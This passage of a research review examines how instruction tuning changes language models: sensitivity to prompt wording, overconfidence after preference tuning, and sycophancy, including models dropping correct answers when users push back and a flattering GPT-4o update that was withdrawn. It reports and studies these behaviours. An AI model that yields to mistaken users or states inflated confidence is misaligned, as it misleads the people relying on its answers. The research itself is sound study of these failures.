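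Choi trained each model on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages under one fixed instruction, then tested it with ten paraphrases not used in training. One training instruction was just the question of whether the passage answers the query, while another added a detailed definition of relevance. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of a ranking score from 0 to 1 across the ten paraphrases.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT, short instruction | After SFT, detailed instruction |
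|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut sensitivity to prompt wording by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model's ranking scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase, so it could hardly do the task with some paraphrases. Much of the gain in stability probably came from learning the task.

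The largest model was already fairly stable. Neither of its changes was statistically reliable, but the difference between them was reliable and appeared in all three training runs. A third training instruction, also with explicit criteria, gave nearly the same result as the detailed one. After training with the detailed instruction, the 8B model's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.73 but its score on the shortest paraphrase fell from 0.70 to 0.69, so average performance can improve without any gain in stability. The effect of the training instruction may not generalize to other models, since Gemma 2 9B showed only a weaker, statistically unreliable difference in the same direction and Mistral 7B showed none.

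### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading

A grading program that compares words can make a stable model look unstable, because it will score "fifty years" and "50 years" differently when the model gives them in response to two wordings of the same question. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They graded the answers first by conventional methods and then with another language model that compared each answer's meaning with a reference answer.

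On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under the conventional method, which compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the model as judge. (The paper gives the range with the model as judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a typo for 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates. The two methods agreed closely on a mathematics benchmark whose grading program recognises equivalent expressions, so the fault lies in rigid matching rather than in automatic grading generally.

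Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation, but their human check supports a weaker claim. Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The figure for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge was 14%, although its accuracy on the full benchmark barely moved. Changes in opposite directions had cancelled out, as in Sadrieh's question-level results.

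The objection also doesn't settle how base and tuned models compare, because Hua and colleagues tested no base models. Base models depart from the expected format more often than tuned models, so rigid grading would probably exaggerate their sensitivity to wording more and make tuning look more helpful than it is. POSIX and the variance share don't use an answer key, so rigid grading can't explain why they were higher in tuned models.

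More flexible scoring doesn't always reduce the measured sensitivity. Choi scored Qwen3-8B on a shopping task in two ways. When the model wrote its answer, sensitivity rose after SFT from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi took the more probable of the two labels instead, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. The model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time, so formatting errors can't explain the difference. Sadrieh found that the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller in every model when the possible answers were ranked by probability than when the model wrote its answer. Sadrieh argues that ranking hides a problem users would meet, because a deployed model has to write its answer without a list of options.

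### Answering a plain request and staying stable

Most of these results are consistent with each other if responding to a plain request and staying stable across paraphrases are treated as separate abilities. A tuned model could answer 80% of questions correctly under each of ten wordings but only 60% correctly under all ten. It would need far less careful prompting than a base model that scores anywhere from 10% to 70% depending on the wording. But for at least one question in five, whether a user gets the right answer would still depend on the wording.

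Tuning reliably improves the first ability. InstructGPT shows this most directly, and the drop in sensitivity in Choi's smallest model looks like the same effect. Stability across paraphrases improves only sometimes. The gains are largest where the tuning data contain similar variation, as FLAN does for multiple-choice templates, and paraphrases of open-ended requests made all four tuned models in the POSIX study less stable. One possible reason is that tuning teaches a model to act on the details of an instruction. A paraphrase that a person would treat as equivalent may change the tone or the length it seems to call for, and a model that follows instructions closely will respond to that. (A user who adds an opinion to the question has changed its content, so the effect of that is a separate matter.)

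### Remedies

The easiest way to reduce sensitivity to wording is to include a worked example in the prompt. In the POSIX study, a second and third example helped little more. Another way is to ask the question in several wordings and combine the answers, but this multiplies the computation and leaves the model unchanged.

Developers can also tune a model on several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh tested this on four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 48 training datasets and 11 test datasets of different kinds. Each dataset had 4 to 15 human-written templates. Models tuned on a single template generally had the lowest accuracy and the highest variance. The choice of template alone changed the average score of Qwen3-8B by 8.4 points, and no template was best for every model. Adding templates helped, though each new one helped less. Mixing all of them at random gave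 the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but did little to make results on individual questions more stable.

Sadrieh traced part of the problem to conflict between phrasings. When one training step included every phrasing of the same example, for 57% of the parameters of Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings produced updates in opposite directions. Averaging the phrasings' updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. To reduce this conflict, a method called Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest 20% of each phrasing's updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the direction in which the updates have the greater total size and averages only the updates in that direction.

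In the two small models, Prompt-TIES and a variant that discards updates at random cut the variance per question roughly in half. Accuracy fell in Llama 3.2 1B, but in Qwen3-0.6B the two methods had the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. The gap between the best and worst templates barely narrowed. The advantage did not carry over to the 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh tuned with LoRA to save computation. The study compares tuning methods only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them made a model steadier than its untuned base.

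Sadrieh also read the small Llama model's answers to six questions on which ordinary mixing had given very inconsistent results. After Prompt-TIES, four of the six got the same answer under every template, and one of those answers was wrong.

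## What tuning does to a model's confidence

A model's confidence, if well calibrated, helps people decide how far to trust answers they can't check. Base models are often well calibrated, but tuning usually raises confidence much more than accuracy, which makes wrong answers harder to pick out.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups that each cover ten percentage points. For each group B, they compare the average confidence, conf(B), with the share of right answers, acc(B), and weight the gap by the size of the group:

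ECE = Σ (|B|/N) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12, so confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. Here the model is overconfident in the top group and underconfident in the bottom one.

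A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is informative, since a model can be calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out this weakness and adds that ECE depends on how researchers divide the answers into groups. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model with the same confidence in every answer would score 0.5, no better than guessing.

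### Why prediction training produces calibrated confidence

Prediction loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If a base model gives its top answer a 70% probability on many questions, but those answers match the text only 60% of the time, lowering the probability to 60% would reduce its loss.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn. For an answer several words long, the adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each possible answer.

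The researchers measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. Across more than 650 tests, base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. Their most common answer to school problems was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

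A model can be well calibrated and still repeat falsehoods, because calibration is measured across many questions. If a model is 60% confident in its preferred answers to 100 questions, and 60 of those answers are true while 40 are popular myths, it is perfectly calibrated but still repeats 40 myths. The training loss rewards agreement with the text, so it doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence will match the facts on questions chosen only for their myths. Calibration also makes some invented facts unavoidable in a base model.

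### The first evidence that tuning harms calibration

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The larger models were well calibrated, and worked examples in the prompt helped. They were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, although this test differed from the original because the models could see the options. The researchers also ran what they called a quick experiment on versions tuned with RLHF, which appeared very badly calibrated on three benchmarks.

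OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same change in a much stronger model. On part of MMLU, the base GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but post-training made the match considerably worse. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice sections of exams. RLHF also greatly improved GPT-4's TruthfulQA score, so tuning can make a model more truthful but less well calibrated.

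Few developers have published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most later evidence therefore comes from open models of moderate size.

### Comparisons of newer models

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

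| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

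Accuracy barely changed, but ECE rose in every pair. The tuned Gemma 3 27B had an accuracy of 47.8% and an ECE of 0.48, which implies an average confidence of about 96% if it was overconfident throughout. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Hu and colleagues found that tuning raised average confidence from around 40% to over 90%.

Tuned models normally run with a chat template, so part of this change could come from the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effects of tuning and format in six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The average ECE on MMLU was 0.06 for the base models with a plain prompt, 0.19 for the tuned models with the same prompt, and 0.22 for the tuned models with their chat templates. Tuning itself therefore accounts for more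 than four-fifths of the increase. The effect varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

The chat format also affected models' confidence when the researchers asked them how likely a given answer was to be right. The researchers placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Models were more confident in the answer when it was in the assistant's turn, whereas sycophancy would make them more confident in the user's answer. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Confidence in a question's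 four options should add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and from 135% to 243% for those in the user's message.

Average calibration can hide the most misleading errors, those a model makes with near certainty. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the wrong answers that models gave with at least 95% confidence on a set of 22,267 factual questions. Five base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers each. Their tuned versions gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

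When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question, 68% of the tuned models' near-certain errors recurred with the same false name. Asking again often reveals that a base model invented its answer, but this check is evidently much less useful after tuning. A measure of how closely the sampled answers agreed in meaning distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones.

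*The Alignment Paradox* attributes most of the increase to the change in the models' weights rather than the chat template, but its own counts don't support this. In the test that separated the two effects, the base Mistral 7B made 63 near-certain errors. The tuned version made 864 without the template and 1,630 with it, so the weights explain about half of the increase. They explain about a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. The exact multiples are also doubtful, because the paper gives two different counts for the tuned Qwen3-8B, 1,768 and 924.

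The template may matter more here than on MMLU because the models wrote their answers out. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a full sentence contains many tokens that are easy to predict. If a name has a probability of 80% and the sentence's five other tokens each have a probability of 99%, the confidence is over 95%. A change in style could therefore raise the confidence of some errors above the threshold without raising the probability of the name.

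### What makes tuned models overconfident

One cause is that preference tuning sharpens the output distribution. It concentrates probability on the answers with the highest reward, but the objective doesn't tie those probabilities to the chance of being right. Suppose a base model assigns two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%. Raising both to the power of 2.5 and rescaling them gives 97% and 3%. A decoding temperature of 2.5 restores the original split. Kadavath and colleagues found that this temperature largely repaired their RLHF models' calibration on all three benchmarks, which suggests that tuning had mostly exaggerated the differences between the base model's probabilities without changing how it ranked the answers.

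Nakkiran and colleagues isolated the stage of training at which this happens by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. SFT minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, whereas DPO's loss on a pair of answers keeps falling as the gap between their probabilities widens, however wide it already is. Repeated training on a pair therefore keeps pushing the probabilities apart.

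Huang, Li and colleagues tested this explanation by capping the gap, more tightly where the model was less certain. In Mistral 7B runs with several passes through the data, the cap reduced near-certain errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. Letting the gap widen without limit therefore causes some of these errors, but most remained with the cap in place.

Narrow tuning data can also harm calibration, even before any preference tuning. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B separately on equal amounts of Alpaca, which a GPT model generated from 175 example tasks, and conversations written by thousands of volunteers. Alpaca harmed calibration more, and calibration generally got worse as training continued. The researchers think Alpaca did more damage because it was less varied, and its responses did cluster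 more closely in meaning. But the datasets also differ in authorship and style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

Tests in other languages show more clearly that confidence can rise without any gain in knowledge. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models and tested them on the same questions in dozens of languages (*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*). In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy didn't change.

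These results seem to conflict with the good calibration of the SFT version of Mistral. The likely explanation is that SFT calibrates a model to its tuning data, which may not resemble the test. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares versions of Qwen3-4B tuned by SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on identical data, which covered all seven tasks in the test. The SFT version had an average ECE of only 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.88, compared with AUROCs of 0.81 for reinforcement learning and 0.79 for DPO.

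RLHF caused no significant further harm to calibration in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which is harder to reconcile with the other results. However, they used LoRA for RLHF, and their SFT runs showed that LoRA limits the damage to calibration. They also started RLHF from a model that was already overconfident after three passes through Alpaca. The result is therefore weak evidence that preference tuning is harmless.

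Reward models can also favour assertive answers directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated this preference in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by giving reward models two copies of the same answer, one ending with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even when judges had rejected the answer. Models tuned with PPO or DPO accordingly stated high confidence more often than their SFT versions did.

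To test whether the reward was responsible, Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that judges had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. Compared with ordinary PPO, tuning Llama 3 8B with the corrected reward model lowered the ECE of its stated confidence on GSM8K by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. A control run that made the same requests for confidence but used the original reward model was less well calibrated. The preference for assertiveness therefore affects the tuned model's stated confidence, but the experiment did not cover its token probabilities.

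### How well the remedies work

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy. Developers choose one temperature using questions with known answers and apply it to every prediction. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, and a model that ranks a false answer above the true one will still do so, but with less confidence. One temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause such distortions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that temperature scaling improved a DPO model's calibration, but that further fine-tuning aimed at calibration achieved a lower ECE.

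Label smoothing is meant to prevent overconfidence during SFT. In ordinary training, the target probability for each token of the example answer is 1. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is just over 0.9, and the other tokens in the vocabulary share the rest equally. Pushing the probability above that target raises the loss. In the multilingual study, ordinary SFT on the OpenHermes dataset raised Gemma 2 2B's ECE from 0.051 to 0.317, while SFT with smoothing left it at 0.044. Accuracy was 37% with or without smoothing. For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on the same data raised ECE from 0.023 to 0.071 without smoothing and to 0.032 with it.

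The benefit was smaller on a second multilingual test, where Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell only from 0.159 to 0.153. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) also found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that smoothing helped the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters much less than the 8-billion version. They attribute this to the combination of a small model and a large vocabulary, which limits how confident the model can become. These experiments stop after SFT, so they don't show whether the benefit would persist through preference tuning.

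Merging combines a base model and its tuned version after training. In its simplest form, each parameter of the merged model is

(1 − λ) × base value + λ × tuned value,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues mostly used a variant that interpolates along a curve. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, the base model scored 31.5% and the tuned one 29.1%, and a merge with λ = 0.7 scored 33.0%. The merge's ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. Unlike temperature scaling, merging can therefore improve accuracy as well, and in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models the gain over the tuned version on MMLU-Pro exceeded four points.

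Some of that gain may come from picking the best λ for each benchmark, although the researchers report that a default of 0.5 also worked well across tests. As λ falls, merged models follow instructions less well and produce more toxic text. Merging also requires access to both sets of weights, which users of most commercial models don't have.

Those users can still ask a model to state its confidence in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, this stated confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples. Calibration improved considerably when the prompt asked for several candidate answers before the confidence. Combined with temperature scaling, this approach often cut ECE by more than half on three datasets, so not all of the improvement comes from the wording of the request.

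Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much worse calibration. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.41 when it stated percentages on MMLU, compared with 0.11 when the researchers took its confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. In all six pairs, the tuned model's stated percentages were less well calibrated than the base model's. But the models had to rate all four options of each question, three of which were wrong. A model that gave 90% every time would have an ECE of 0.65 on this test, even if it would have picked the right option when asked to choose one. The two studies are therefore compatible. Stated confidence can be a good guide to whether a model's own chosen answers are right, but some models give high confidence to almost any answer they are asked to rate.

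In the same experiments, presenting the answer as the user's own lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Because three of the four options were wrong, anything that lowers confidence would tend to lower ECE. But ECE also fell on average when the models answered mathematics problems and open-ended questions without a list of options, so the technique is worth trying when a user can't change the model.

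Developers can also reward calibration alongside correct answers during reinforcement learning. *CALIBER* (2026) does this for the confidence a model states before and after it reasons. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model tuned with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but its confidence after reasoning was the most useful of any method tested for identifying reliable answers.

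## Agreeing with mistaken users, and when in training it begins

Models often change their answer when a user states a wrong one, or objects to a right one without giving a reason. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether this sycophancy comes from pretraining or from preference tuning. Much of the disagreement arises because they have measured different behaviours, especially whether a model follows a claim in the prompt and whether it drops an answer after an objection.

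### Human text or human approval

A model's tendency to agree with mistaken users could plausibly begin in pretraining or in preference tuning. In ordinary text, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" makes B more likely to come up again, so a good predictor should raise B's probability. Preference tuning would have a similar effect if judges favoured answers that agreed with the user.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies in which a user described their views, then asked for an opinion on a related question. As Yao and colleagues recount, large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. Jerry Wei and colleagues later found the same tendency in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and more of it after instruction tuning. But the blogger nostalgebraist reran some of the 2022 questions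 on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case that human approval causes sycophancy. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all were sycophantic. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

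Sharma and colleagues tested whether human judgements reward agreement with the user. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, by 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

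The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It gave a higher score to a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception than to a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 samples. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

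Agreement isn't always a fault, since a user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared the answers people preferred with the alternatives in three datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
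| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the gap between "more" and "less" was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People's preferences evidently depend on who they are and how researchers ask the question.

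A weak preference can still have a large effect on a tuned model. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.35. At the optimum of preference tuning, that difference would roughly double the odds of the agreeable answer if β were 0.5, and multiply them by about 35 if β were 0.1. This assumes that agreement itself raises the reward, rather than something that often accompanies it.

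In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the checks that decided the release measured sycophancy. The episode is good evidence that rewarding user approval can make a tuned model more sycophantic, but it provides little evidence about when in training the tendency begins.

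### The model's lead and the user's push

A changed answer reflects the size of the model's lead as well as the user's influence. For a model's own answer a and a suggested answer x, the lead that Yao and colleagues measure is

lead = ln p(a) − ln p(x),

and the push is the lead without the user's claim minus the lead with it. The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

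Suppose the right answer is twice as probable as a wrong answer, B, under a base model and 100 times as probable under a tuned model. A user then suggests B.

| Model | Odds before | Lead | Push | Odds after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1 to 2 | Changes to B |
| Tuned | 100 to 1 | 4.61 | 3.00 | 5 to 1 | Stays the same |

The user's claim moved the tuned model more than twice as far as the base model, but only the base model changed its answer. A test that counts changed answers would therefore rate the tuned model as less sycophantic.

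Real models show this pattern. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lineages on four multiple-choice datasets. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three datasets and by up to 17 on TruthfulQA. The tuned models with larger leads changed their answers less often than their base models, but the user's claim didn't push them any less.

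### Following a claim and dropping an answer

A claim placed before the question had some influence on every base model that Yao and colleagues tested. The researchers varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke. A professor's claim influenced the base models more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers then made ten comparisons between sources or wordings in each lineage and dataset to see whether post-training changed this ranking. In 196 of 200 cases, the same source or wording had more influence on both the base and released models.

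Some of this effect comes from merely mentioning an option rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. In the base models, the unreliable stranger's opinion had about the same influence as this sentence, while a professor's or user's opinion multiplied the odds of the model choosing the named option by roughly another 2.7. Post-training raised the extra influence of professors and users considerably in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly at all in the models built on Llama 3.1.

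The result was different in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers compared models on questions where their leads were similar. The base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers, except for Qwen2.5 on questions where its lead was small. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model at every size of lead. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the fifth of questions where their leads were smallest, and between 6% and 52% where their leads were largest.

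Models switched answers more often when the user named an alternative than when the user only expressed doubt. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, post-trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When it came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61% to 100%. Several models switched almost as often when their lead was large. Base models also switched. Llama 3.1's base version did so on about half of the questions, however large its lead was.

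### Following the behaviour through pretraining

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covered far more of training, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Its main test used 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is dangerously allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, making it "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another. The user then disagreed, and the model gave a second verdict.

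Models sometimes change such a verdict without any pressure. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B had a 46% chance of changing it after the user only mentioned having looked at the question again. Huang and Cai therefore subtracted the probability of a change after this neutral remark from the probability after an opposing opinion. A score of 0.5 means the opinion added 50 percentage points.

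In most lineages, models already agreed with mistaken users before post-training, but the behaviour began at different points. OLMo 3 7B's score for this behaviour rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the training mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B showed the behaviour from its first available checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B's score stayed low throughout pretraining, although its data included some instruction-style text, and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at supervised fine-tuning. Scores typically changed by 0.11 between the base and released models, with some rising and others falling.

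Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model yielded on. Huang and Cai tested how well each checkpoint's pattern of yielding predicted the released model's pattern. Their score measures the improvement over a prediction based on answers given without pressure, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect prediction. For six OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models, the DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98 on the moral accounts. The base model scored at most 0.15, and a model tuned from the same base in a different way scored at most 0.44. OLMo 2 32B was an exception, because most of its pattern formed after DPO, during reinforcement learning.

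In the peanut story, two models with the same base reacted very differently to an opposing opinion. In one version of the test, the opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1. A safety test on one of these models would therefore be a poor guide to the other's vulnerabilities. Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the OLMo 3 base, without SFT, kept more of the base model's pattern.

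By contrast, Itzhak and colleagues found that the base model influenced the pattern of cognitive biases more than the tuning data did. The two results are compatible because Itzhak and colleagues compared scores for 32 kinds of bias, while Huang and Cai compared individual questions after controlling for the answers given without pressure.

### Why the studies disagree about giving up answers

Yao and colleagues attribute dropping an answer mainly to post-training, but Huang and Cai usually found it earlier. Several differences in design probably contribute.

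One difference is whose answer the model gives up. Yao's team counted only questions that the model had answered correctly by itself. A planted verdict may be one the model never favoured, and half of the planted verdicts contradict the other half, so abandoning one can be a correction.

The effect also depends on the kind of objection. The larger study's main score measures how models respond when a user states the opposite opinion. This resembles the named alternative, which also shifted the answers of Llama 3.1's base version. In OLMo 3 7B, asking only "Are you sure?" had almost no effect beyond that of the neutral remark, but blunter challenges had an additional effect.

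The subject and the prompt format also change the result. Huang and Cai repeated their test on 240 factual claims, with the conversation either labelled "User" and "Assistant" in plain text or formatted with the model's chat template. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B and three models tuned from it are much closer to those of the smaller study.

| Model | Score with plain labels | Score with chat template |
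|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Meta's tuned version | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Yielding was low in the base model and higher in all three tuned ones, but this pattern didn't always hold for factual claims. With plain labels, the 70-billion-parameter base version scored 0.20, above all three of its tuned versions. The base OLMo 3 7B scored 0.39 on factual claims with plain labels and 0.26 with the chat template. OLMo 3's midtraining included instruction data, so its base model had already been trained on the kind of conversation in which the behaviour appears. The jump in yielding during midtraining is visible only with plain labels, because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check with the chat template.

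### Supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning

If post-training adds sycophancy, the cause may be a stage other than preference tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to track sycophancy in three open models through their training. In the rebuttal test, the user challenges a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. The opinion test uses the questions from Perez and colleagues, on which a neutral model would score 50%. The social test measures behaviour such as validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

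| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
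| Social, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest single increase after SFT came in OLMo 3's last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, which raised the opinion score by nearly 12 points. On the social test, most of the increase had occurred by the end of SFT.

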